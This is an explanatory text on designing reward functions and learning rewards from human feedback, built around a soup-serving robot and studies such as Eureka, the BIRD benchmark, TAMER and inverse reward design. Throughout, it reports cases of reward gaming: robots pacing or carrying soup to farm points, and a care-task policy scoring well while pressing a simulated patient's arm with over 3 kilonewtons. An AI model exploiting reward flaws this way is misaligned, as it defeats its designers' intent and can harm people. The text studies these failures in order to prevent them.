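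Better cameras would help with the grapes, but they would help less with judging how hard a gripper squeezes a glass, because a firm grip and a dangerous one can look the same until the glass breaks. An ordinary camera also doesn't measure temperature, so soup that has stood on the counter for twenty minutes may look fit to serve.

Other criteria aren't visible. Two guests at table 7 might order the same soup, one without cream because of an allergy. If the bowls look alike, the same photograph could show a correct delivery or a dangerous one, depending on who ordered which soup.

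### Scales, order records and a button for the guest

A restaurant can provide information that a model judging laboratory videos lacks. The order system can link each bowl to a table and a seat. A scale under the tray can register when a bowl is removed, a thermometer can check the soup, and a force sensor in the wrist can measure the grip. Four of the sources behind FailBench include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only pictures, so it is still unclear how much the extra data would help.

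The guest could also press a button to confirm that the right soup has arrived, which would help even if guests were sometimes careless. Suppose the classifier always mistakes table 3 for table 7 in the evening, and the robot earns its 10 points only if a guest also confirms the delivery. If guests at table 3 confirm a soup they didn't order one time in five, a trip to table 3 earns an average of 1.4 points instead of 9.4. If guests at table 7 forget to confirm one time in five, the correct delivery still earns more, at an average of 5.0 points. Everitt and colleagues similarly concluded in theoretical work that richer data can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensor errors.

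The second check works because guests and cameras make mistakes for different reasons. A second camera facing the same evening glare would add little. The attempt also has to end the first time the robot sets the soup down. If the robot may keep offering the soup at table 3 until someone presses the button, and each offer has the same one-in-five chance of a press, it needs five tries on average and earns 8.6, which is again more than it earns for the correct delivery.

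Each source of evidence also has gaps. The tray gets lighter whether a guest takes the bowl or the bowl falls off. A waiter may enter the wrong table, and the robot will then deliver to it without any sensor reporting an error. Guests will tire of pressing buttons, so a restaurant might ask for confirmation only during training or for a sample of deliveries. A guest can confirm that the bowl holds the right soup, but can't know whether it came through the kitchen.

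## How well do people and language models write reward functions?

Most practitioners write reward functions by trial and error. They write one, train a robot on it, watch what the robot does and change the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They then watched 30 experts work on a task far simpler than serving soup.

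### Experts and a hungry agent

The task takes place on a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated agent is hungry unless it ate at the last step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

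A correct reward function would give 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, for example by giving the agent points for not being thirsty.

For 53% of the participants, the final reward function did not encode the task, meaning that its best policy did worse than the best policy for the simple rule in at least one layout of the grid. Many of these reward functions worked in easy layouts. 83% of the participants had a valid reward function when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

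The main mistake was to score each situation by how good it is, although the agent maximises the sum of rewards. In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of participants reasoned this way. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. This participant considered thirst worse than hunger, so gave 0.3 for "hungry but not thirsty" and −0.35 for "thirsty but not hungry".

As a ranking of moments, this looks sensible. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.2 to 0.3 points per step, depending on how often thirst still strikes. A successful trip to the food earns less:

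- nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: +2.7
- about nine steps of eating: +9
- the step at which thirst returns: −0.35
- nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty: −9
- one drink: +0.3

That comes to 2.65 points over 29 steps, or about 0.09 per step. Many trips go worse, since the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

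Someone designing a reward function for a soup-carrying robot would make the same mistake by giving it 0.2 points for every step with a full bowl on the tray, because they want the bowl to stay full. After the penalty of 0.1 points per step, the robot would still gain 0.1 points per step by carrying the soup around, much as it gained by pacing when the designer rewarded progress.

Many participants also overfitted their rewards, ending up with numbers that suited one learning algorithm or setting and worked badly with others. Booth and colleagues took every reward function that a participant had tried and trained agents on it with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several and whose final one worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that beat their final choice by at least four steps without hunger per attempt with at least one algorithm.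 That is a low threshold, but some gaps were much larger. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per attempt, averaged over training, and the submitted one gave 0.2.

A larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did while learning from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A designer who found the best reward function for one discount factor would therefore have learned almost nothing about which was best for the other.

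The "experts" were mostly students, including seven undergraduates, and they had one hour. Professional designers have more time, but they also have to set far more than four numbers, and it is harder to spot a service robot's mistakes than to notice that an agent never eats.

### A score for checking rewards

More experienced people have struggled too. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the weights on eight predefined terms in the reward function of Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, were told which clip in each pair a domain expert preferred, and could check whether their weights gave that clip the higher return. They did not train a lander while setting the weights.

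Five participants worked with only this information. Landers trained on their final weights reached the pad 20% of the time on average. The reported spread implies that one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. Six participants also saw an alignment score, and their landers averaged 63%. Ignoring ties, the score is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of comparisons

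where an agreement is a pair in which the reward function gives the higher return to the clip that the expert preferred.

Suppose the owner compares the 30-step soup delivery with each of the three alternatives and prefers the delivery every time. The first reward function agrees with the owner only that delivering the soup is better than refusing the order, so it scores (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Rewarding only deliveries to table 7 raises the score to 0.33, and adding a kitchen penalty of 0.5 raises it to 1. None of the three comparisons involves a 60-step detour, so the final reward function gets a perfect score even though its penalty fails once the salad bar is in place.

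The alignment score made the work less tiring, but not much shorter. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. In an earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), the same score helped 11 people choose between ready-made rewards for the hungry agent, raising their rate of good choices by 41%. Both samples are tiny, and the score's help depends on somebody first judging examples of behaviour.

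### People with no training

A restaurant owner is unlikely to tune eight weights. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what people can do with a simpler interface. Of the 409 adults they recruited online, 34% had some programming experience and 8% had some experience with reinforcement learning. Each participant programmed a simulated household robot for three of ten tasks, such as taking coffee to a person in an unknown room or clearing the toys from the kitchen.

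Ayalew and colleagues randomly assigned participants to write one of four kinds of program, all by dragging blocks together on a screen. With goals only, people stated what they wanted and marked each goal as high, medium or low priority. The software turned these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and worked out a policy. With the full decision problem, people also had to list the actions the robot might need and the features of the home that mattered. The other two kinds used no reinforcement learning.

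| What people wrote | Correct programs | Average number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of steps | 72% | 6.2 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 |
| The full decision problem | 51% | 8.7 |

People who stated goals wrote the shortest programs but took about as long as the others and made more mistakes than people who wrote out the steps. Those who stated goals rated their confidence at 4.05 out of 5, although 40% of their programs were wrong.

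When a task had many possibilities to cover, such as a toy that could be in any room, people did better by stating the goal (where the toy should end up) than by writing an if-then rule for every case. Working in a dining room where guests move around is more like that task than like a fixed errand.

The most common error with goals, in 34% of the wrong programs, was to list every step of the task as a goal instead of the final result. Suppose someone wants coffee delivered and enters three high-priority goals: be in the kitchen, hold the coffee, and have the coffee with the person. If the points for separate goals add up, the robot earns 10 at every step while it holds the coffee in the kitchen and only 5 once it has delivered it, so it would do best to stay in the kitchen. The user has made much the same mistake as the experts, who also used rewards to rate each stage of the job.

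In one task, the robot had to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person came in, so avoiding the person had to take priority over being in the kitchen. Of the incorrect goal-only programs, 30% did not put such goals in a clear order. Another 20% contained a goal that made sense to the user but not for a robot that senses only the room it is in and remembers nothing. For example, such a robot can confirm "no toys in the kitchen" only while it is in the kitchen. Among people who had to specify the full decision problem, 49% of those who made mistakes left out an action or a feature that the robot needed.

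These results probably overstate how well the lay users did. Ayalew and colleagues assumed a robot that could already find its way and pick things up, and for most tasks they checked only the end state. A program that brought the coffee through a forbidden room would have counted as correct. The 60% also can't be compared with the experts' 47%, because the tasks were different and the lay users chose among three priority levels, while the experts had to pick numbers.

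### Language models in the loop

Language models can take over the trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a loop around GPT-4 that many later systems have copied:

1. Generate. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
2. Train. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
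3. Evaluate. A separate task score, such as the share of attempts that succeed, measures how well each policy does the job.
4. Revise. The software keeps the best candidate and describes in text how each part of its reward changed during training. The language model uses this to write 16 new versions.

After five rounds, the loop returns the best reward function it has found. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, GPT-4's rewards beat the task designers' rewards 83% of the time. Ma and colleagues kept the algorithm settings that suited the designers' rewards, but their loop had the advantage of searching through dozens of candidates with the task score as a guide.

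The language model could also improve a reward that a person had written, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues took this to suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. The Lunar Lander study fits this view, since most unaided practitioners failed even though they were given the right eight terms.

For the soup robot, the result depends on the task score in the third step. If the score is the share of bowls that reach table 7, a reward that sends the robot through the kitchen and one that sends it around the kitchen both get 100%, so the loop has no basis for choosing the second. Somebody still has to think of the kitchen when writing the score.

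In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a person watches a video of the trained robot and types what is wrong, and the language model rewrites the reward function in response. A four-legged robot told to lie down ended up with the wrong side up, and one sentence about which side should face up was enough to fix it. In an example closer to household work, a person who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not think to add that it should pull the handle, not the edge of the door.

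Without any comments, GPT-4's rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 simulated object-handling tasks. Comments raised the success rate on a hard cube-stacking task from zero to almost 100% within two rounds, but only when the first attempt was reasonably good. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, so restaurant staff might do worse. Their test was more realistic than most because they also ran policies for picking up and stacking cubes on a real robot arm, but it didn't test whether a reward protects guests.

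Comments from people can also change what the robot is good at. Ma and colleagues used written comments to guide the reward for a running humanoid, then showed videos to 20 people who had not been involved. Although this robot ran a little slower than the one with the highest task score, a large majority preferred it for its steadier gait.

### Comparing the methods

By 2026 there were many variants of this loop, and each had its own tests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under the same conditions. The team compared six methods on 21 simulated tasks, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds, and the sixth trained far fewer.

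*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) is one of the six works without a task score. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues argued that a success rate gives little insight into what a robot has learned. Their method, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks, and a vision-language model judges images of the robot on each one. In their own tests, RDA's policies followed instructions much better than those of other methods and succeeded about as often.

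In the BIRD comparison, the methods' results were surprisingly close. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of only the best one, did best overall and trailed only RDA on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. RDA's results varied more on the humanoid and assistive tasks, where images often don't show whether the robot has succeeded.

The team also switched 30 design choices on one at a time. Four clearly helped:

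- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results instead of the raw record
- using task success to rank the candidates
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation

Most of the others, including many of the team's own ideas, showed no clear benefit. The nine tasks in this experiment involved robot arms and simple walking or swimming bodies, so it is unclear whether the same four choices would help a robot that feeds or washes a person.

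The team started from RDA, tried 24 configurations and, by combining a few simple choices, arrived at a method that clearly beat it. A second version, which ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward, came first overall. But the search does not seem to work by recovering the reward the benchmark's designers had in mind. Over five rounds, the rewards mostly got no closer to it, and how close they were had almost no relation to how well the policies scored.

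### A high score and a crushed arm

The BIRD tasks most like service work come from Assistax, a set of simulations in which a robot arm helps a person in need of care, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch. On the scratching task, one policy earned at least 75% of the score that counts as success under the benchmark's own reward. But at one point it pressed the simulated patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

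The benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force, but they evidently weighed too little, or had the wrong form, to stop the robot. The same policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect what patients prefer. A real care robot would presumably have a limit on its force that no reward could override, much as a serving robot has keep-out zones.

The humanoid tasks had a similar problem. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine scored more than 75% of the success mark, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The team then hand-wrote two policies that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these scored about as high.

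To see whether the benchmark scores match human judgement more generally, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for how fully the robot completed its task. The table shows the correlation between their ratings and the scores.

| Tasks | Clips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with objects (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving bodies (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistive care (Assistax) | 70 | 0.36 |
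| Humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.26 |

The figure for care tasks is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.76. Both raters helped write the study, so they knew the tasks better than most people and had an interest in the outcome, but they didn't know which method had produced each clip.

When human ratings and benchmark scores match weakly, either could be wrong. On the care tasks, the raters seem to have been too generous, because the arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot. Their average was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark's was 0.24. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark was more generous, with an average of 0.33 compared with the raters' 0.10. A care home that relied on videos alone or on the benchmark's reward alone could therefore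 approve a bad robot.

Claude Opus 5 also rated the clips, and was about as accurate as the people when the robot did badly. When the robot did well, the model's ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice the error of the people's ratings. This will make it harder for a method that ranks rewards by such ratings to improve a policy that is already good. Human inspection during the study also revealed inaccurate task descriptions and camera views that hid the result. The model had scored clips even when the view hid the result.

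*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesizes that better reward writers will widen the gap between scores and intended behaviour, unless the score covers how the robot does the job. The experiments don't test this, because the same model wrote every reward function. The hypothesis is at least consistent with the soup example, where a more capable search for the highest return only finds table 3 sooner. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes automatic checks that flag faulty rewards during revision, but checks based on success raised false alarms on movement tasks that had no yes-or-no measure of success.

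### Writing a reward without running the robot

All these loops need a simulator. In most of the BIRD comparison, each policy trained for a million steps, and a full search took 40 policies. A single soup robot taking one step per second would need about 15 months to complete that search.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that builds a reward function without running the robot or a simulator. In the first stage, one language model interviews another, which plays the people affected by the task. Together they produce a short list of measurable quantities, with code to compute each one and a guess at its range. In the second stage, the software generates pairs of outcomes within those ranges, and judgments about which outcome is better determine the weight of each quantity.

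For the soup, the list might include the total number of steps and the number of steps in the kitchen. One question could be whether the owner prefers a delivery with 60 steps and none in the kitchen to one with 12 steps and 4 in the kitchen. If the owner prefers the first, and each step costs 0.1, then the kitchen penalty p has to satisfy

−0.1 × 60 > −0.1 × 12 − 4p

which means that p is above 1.2. This is the penalty the designer needed after the owner put in the salad bar, and the question works just as well before the salad bar exists. The software picks pairs on which the weights still in play disagree most, and each pair differs in at most two quantities so that it is easier to judge.

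Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Each simulation had a known "true" reward, and they measured how closely the EARS reward matched its ranking of 500 recorded attempts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 2,000 simulated answers that included some errors, EARS scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin tasks. When the software made up outcomes from the simulator's raw variables instead of the short list of quantities, the match on the two insulin rewards fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07.

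Another option is to describe the goals to a language model and ask it for a reward function, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with Gemini 3. Even with a very detailed description, which another model had derived from the true formula, the reward was often no better than one written without any description of the goals. When a language model instead used the same description to answer the questions about pairs, EARS did better in nearly all cases, though not for one of the traffic rewards. Gemini 3 thus seems to be better at using a description to compare two outcomes than at turning it into weights, a little like the experts who knew which quantities mattered.

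These tests used no robots, and no people answered the questions. A restaurant owner is unlikely to answer 2,000 questions, so a language model would probably have to answer most of them from a page of instructions. If neither model's first-stage output includes spills, no question will cover them. It is also unclear whether people can sensibly judge made-up outcomes, some of which are physically impossible, such as a delivery that avoids the kitchen and reaches table 7 in three steps.

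## How does a robot learn a reward from human feedback?

People can often recognise a bad delivery even if they would not have listed it as a mistake in advance. A restaurant owner who never thought to ban the robot from the kitchen, for example, will still object when it carries soup through there. Learning from human feedback uses this ability. People react to what the robot does, and software estimates a reward function that would explain their reactions. Researchers call this function a learned reward or a reward model.

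In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues named cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks for which it isn't clear how to write a suitable reward. They wanted a method that would also work for behaviour people can recognise but not demonstrate. In principle a person could score every step of the training, but a learner may need thousands of hours of experience, so a reward function learned from human feedback does most of the scoring. In their experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the simulated robots did.

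### Comparing two deliveries

In a preference comparison, a person sees two robot behaviours and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent answers this way than when they had to give scores. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The robot makes attempts with its current policy, and the software cuts clips of one or two seconds from them.
2. A person watches two clips and picks one, marks them as equally good, or declines to compare them.
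3. The software adjusts the learned reward so that it fits all the answers so far.
4. A learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward, which leads to new behaviour and new clips.

The third step needs a rule that links rewards to answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If clips A and B have returns R_A and R_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

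P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The chance that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between their returns. Equal returns give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The model assumes that people sometimes choose the worse clip, but less often when the difference is large. Researchers still use it, for example in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025).

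Suppose the soup robot knows that the owner values a delivery to table 7 at 10 points and charges 0.1 per step, but doesn't know the penalty p for each step in the kitchen. The long route returns 7.0 and the short one 8.8 − 4p, so the chance that the owner prefers the long route is

1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 1.8)))

This is the logistic function of 4p − 1.8. It equals 0.14 if p is 0 and 0.90 if p is 1.

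Say the robot starts out thinking that these two values of p are equally likely. The owner watches both deliveries and picks the long route. By Bayes' rule, the probability that p is 1 becomes

0.900 / (0.900 + 0.142) ≈ 0.86

| The owner's answers | Probability that p is 1 |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 |
| Long route | 0.86 |
| Long route twice | 0.98 |
| Long route once, short route once | 0.42 |

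The owner has never mentioned a penalty or a number. Two answers are enough here because the one unknown quantity has only two possible values.

In practice p could be any number, so the software searches for the value that makes the actual answers most probable. If the staff answer the question ten times and choose the long route nine times, the best fit is p = 1.0. If they choose it all ten times, there is no best fit, because a higher p always makes those answers slightly more probable. Christiano and colleagues' learned reward was a neural network with many adjustable weights. They dealt with this problem by penalising large weights and testing the fit on answers they had held back.

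They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a single mistaken answer could badly mislead the robot. If p is 5, the plain formula gives the owner about one chance in 80 million of choosing the short route, so choosing it once by mistake would all but rule that value out. With the assumption, the chance is never below 5%. The robot also learns more slowly, and the owner's first answer raises the probability that p is 1 to 0.83 instead of 0.86.

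Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal whether the learned reward is too high or too low by the same amount at every step, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns equally. This doesn't matter when every attempt lasts equally long, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. But a soup delivery ends when the bowl is on the table, so if the learned reward were too high at every step, the robot could again earn the most reward by carrying the soup around forever. A designer can avoid this by asking the owner to compare whole deliveries of different lengths.

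The formula can also mispredict choices between short clips. Suppose one clip shows the robot turning towards the kitchen and the other shows it turning towards the dining room. Neither contains a step in the kitchen, so both have the same return under the owner's true reward, and the formula predicts that the owner is equally likely to choose either. But the owner will probably have a clear preference, because it is obvious where each turn leads. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) therefore assumes that people add the reward they expect after the clip to the reward in it. Under this assumption, software can recover the right reward even if people have mistaken beliefs about the robot's surroundings.

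Christiano and colleagues kept the simpler formula, so their software would credit the turn itself. This can speed up learning, as reward shaping does. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as the true reward. With 1,400 artificial answers, the results were slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward sped up learning in this way. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made in less than an hour.

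The questions have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, the learned reward covered only behaviour that an untrained learner produces. In the video game Pong, this sometimes led to a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made the rallies very long. Similarly, if a soup robot had only moved slowly during the early comparisons, its learned reward would be unreliable for turning a corner quickly.

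### Choosing the next question

People have limited time to compare trips, so the choice of pairs matters. Comparing the trip to table 3 with the long route to table 7 would teach the robot nothing about p, because neither trip enters the kitchen.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different sample of people's answers. The software then drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones for which the models' predictions differed most. The researchers called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

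A more principled method is to calculate each question's expected information gain, which is how much the answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty, averaged over the person's possible answers. Suppose the robot is now sure that p is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. It could show the owner the same two deliveries again, or ask about a restaurant where the detour takes 60 steps.

| Question | Chance of choosing the detour if p is 1 | If p is 2 | Expected information |
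|---|---|---|---|
| Detour of 30 steps or kitchen | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.05 bits |
| Detour of 60 steps or kitchen | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.38 bits |

One bit of information would settle which value is right. The second question gives about eight times as much information as the first, because the owner would almost certainly answer the first the same way in either case. But to ask the second question, somebody must be able to show the owner a 60-step detour in a simulator, or at least describe one.

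Mehta and Losey (2024) used this measure for robot arms in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*. It favours pairs for which several learned rewards give confident predictions that contradict each other. A pair doesn't qualify if the person would find both options equally good, however unsure the robot is about the answer.

### Approval and disapproval

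Comparisons are only one kind of feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and argued that the field relies too heavily on comparisons. One of its examples is a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep things. The paper suggested that the owners should be able to show the robot where things go or comment on what it does.

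The simplest alternative is to praise or scold the robot while it works. In a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the trainer does this with two buttons, worth +1 and −1. A waiter could press the −1 button whenever the soup robot turns towards the kitchen.

TAMER assumes that a button press already takes an action's later consequences into account, since the waiter disapproves of the turn because of where it leads. The robot therefore learns to predict the approval for each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future approval, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If it did, a waiter who approved every step towards table 7 could make the robot pace back and forth again.

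The method also has to allow for the trainer's reaction time. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal spread each button press over what the robot had done 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. Knox used the buttons to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi five behaviours, including going up to an object, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. The first took 27 minutes of active training, and the others took 5 to 10 minutes each. Knox used the same code each time and changed only the feedback and how the object was moved.

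Most of the failed sessions had one of two causes. The robot took a moment to start moving after choosing an action, so some presses counted towards the wrong action. When the object left the range of the tracking cameras, the robot kept acting on the object's last known position, while Knox judged the robot's behaviour by the object's real position. An alarm for lost tracking solved the second problem. A waiter in a busy restaurant could easily misjudge a robot in the same way, because nobody can tell by looking at a robot what its sensors have missed.

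Knox helped invent the method, so we can't infer much from these times about how quickly a waiter could train a robot. TAMER also requires the trainer to teach the right action in each situation, so a waiter can't approve only the final delivery and leave the robot to work out the route.

### Demonstrations and corrections

A waiter could also show the robot what to do by steering it along the route to table 7, or by guiding its arm as it sets down the bowl. The robot then looks for a reward under which this behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to reward. It assumes that the waiter could have demonstrated anything the robot can do, and chose something close to the best.

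A demonstration can teach a robot more than a comparison because it rules out more alternatives. When the owner compares two routes to table 7, the robot learns nothing about table 3. Suppose the robot knows that p is 1 but thinks it equally likely that the owner wants the soup at table 7 or would accept any table. If any table would do, delivering to table 3 would return 9.4, and a waiter choosing among the four behaviours in the example would demonstrate the long route to table 7 only 8% of the time. If only table 7 counts, the waiter would demonstrate that route 90% of the time. Seeing it demonstrated once therefore raises the probability that only table 7 counts from 50% to 92%.

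The inference is wrong if the robot misjudges what the waiter could have done. If the kitchen door was locked that day, the waiter had to go around, and a robot that doesn't know about the lock will wrongly count the demonstration as evidence of a kitchen penalty.

Corrections are useful when the robot already does most of the task well. A person pushes the robot's arm while it moves, for example to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot infers that the corrected motion is better than what it was about to do. It assumes that the person pushed the arm deliberately to improve the motion.

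Mehta and Losey combined demonstrations, corrections and comparisons to learn a single reward. For each demonstration or correction, the software generates slightly distorted copies of the movement and trains the reward model to score the person's version higher. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as if the person had compared the movement with each copy. If the waiter's hand shook, some copies will be smoother than the original, and the robot will learn from them that shaking is good.

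Their tests with simulated people included two tasks with a cup of coffee. In one, the robot had to carry the cup to its destination without passing over a laptop. Each simulated person gave feedback six times, and the robot did better with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than with only one or two of these kinds. It also did about as well as an older method that was given a list of the quantities that mattered, such as the distance to the laptop. This is encouraging, because a designer who has to list those quantities can forget one. But the simulated people followed a known reward, which no real person does.

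Mehta and Losey's robot computes its movement directly from the learned reward. Learning to move by trial and error would be slow, and possibly dangerous with a person holding the arm. Computing the movement works for an arm whose mechanics are well known, but it would be harder in a dining room full of guests, because nobody can calculate how they will move.

### Comments in ordinary language

A sentence of feedback can tell the robot what was wrong and where, which is more than the one yes-or-no answer it gets from a comparison. In Text2Reward, a language model used such comments to rewrite the code of a reward function. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) instead used a language model to translate each comment into a list of places labeled "good" or "bad", and then learned a reward from these labels.

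Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested this with 26 participants, who watched a simulated agent cross a small grid with furniture on it. The participants could see the correct path, but the agent could not. At first, many comments were useless to the language model, GPT-4o. One person told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, although the agent had to find both. The researchers then gave participants short instructions, such as to refer to the furniture and not to earlier attempts.

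With these instructions, the agent followed the whole path correctly after four comments in 25.5% of the experiments. It never did this when participants had no instructions, or when they compared pairs of attempts instead. One reason is that a comment can refer to a place the robot has never visited, such as the square above the clock, while a comparison covers only behaviour the person has seen.

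About 29% of the labels were wrong even with the instructions. Newer language models reduced the agent's errors by a further 23% to 30%, and today's models are probably better. The task also suited the method, because every square was either on the path or off it. A comment like "Not through the kitchen" fits that format, but "Drive more gently" concerns how the robot moves, and the participants' instructions told them to avoid describing movements.

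### One model of human choice

These kinds of feedback look very different, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula can cover them. They treated every reaction as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thinks of it as one. Each option c stands for some robot behaviour with return R(c), and the chance that the person chooses it is

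P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / (sum of exp(β R(c′)) over all options c′)

β (beta) expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. If β were 0.1, the owner's first choice of the long route would raise the probability that p is 1 from 0.50 to only 0.55.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
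| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour the person picks |
| Demonstration | Everything the robot could do | The behaviour the person demonstrates |
| Physical correction | All possible pushes | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Instruction | All instructions the person might give | Any behaviour that obeys the instruction |
| Approval or disapproval | The two buttons | What the robot did, or what the person expected instead |
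| Off switch | Switching the robot off or letting it continue | Standing still from now on, or the rest of the plan |

The formula helps the robot interpret instructions that are incomplete when taken literally. For example, a robot could obey "don't go through the kitchen" by refusing every order. But an owner who wanted the robot to do nothing would have chosen a different instruction, such as "stay at the counter". Because the formula compares the instruction with others the owner might have given, the robot can work out that the owner still wants the soup delivered.

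The table's account of approval differs from TAMER's. Jeon and colleagues cited studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how its performance compared with their expectations. If a robot's owner does the same, a delivery that earns praise in the first week may earn none in the fourth because the owner has come to expect it, even though they like it just as much.

When the owner uses the off switch, the estimate of p depends strongly on what other options the owner had. Suppose the owner stops the robot at the kitchen door after 4 steps. If the only alternative was to let it continue, the owner gave up a delivery to prevent 4 steps in the kitchen, so p is probably above 2.3. But the owner may have stopped the robot and then carried the soup to the table. In that case the owner gave up very little, and the true p could be much lower.

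Because one formula describes all the feedback, the robot can combine it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual reactions, if each reaction depends only on the reward and not on the other reactions. The robot can also calculate which kind of feedback to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

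### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a choice, so the robot can treat the function as more evidence about what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for robots that enter situations their designer did not foresee.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes to a map that also contains lava. A robot that takes its reward formula literally may drive through the lava, because the formula has no penalty for it.

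Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose a formula that works well in the setting it was written for. In symbols,

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and R is the return, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the design setting. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward. On Alice's maps, a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour as one with no penalty. The robot therefore can't conclude from the missing penalty that lava is harmless.

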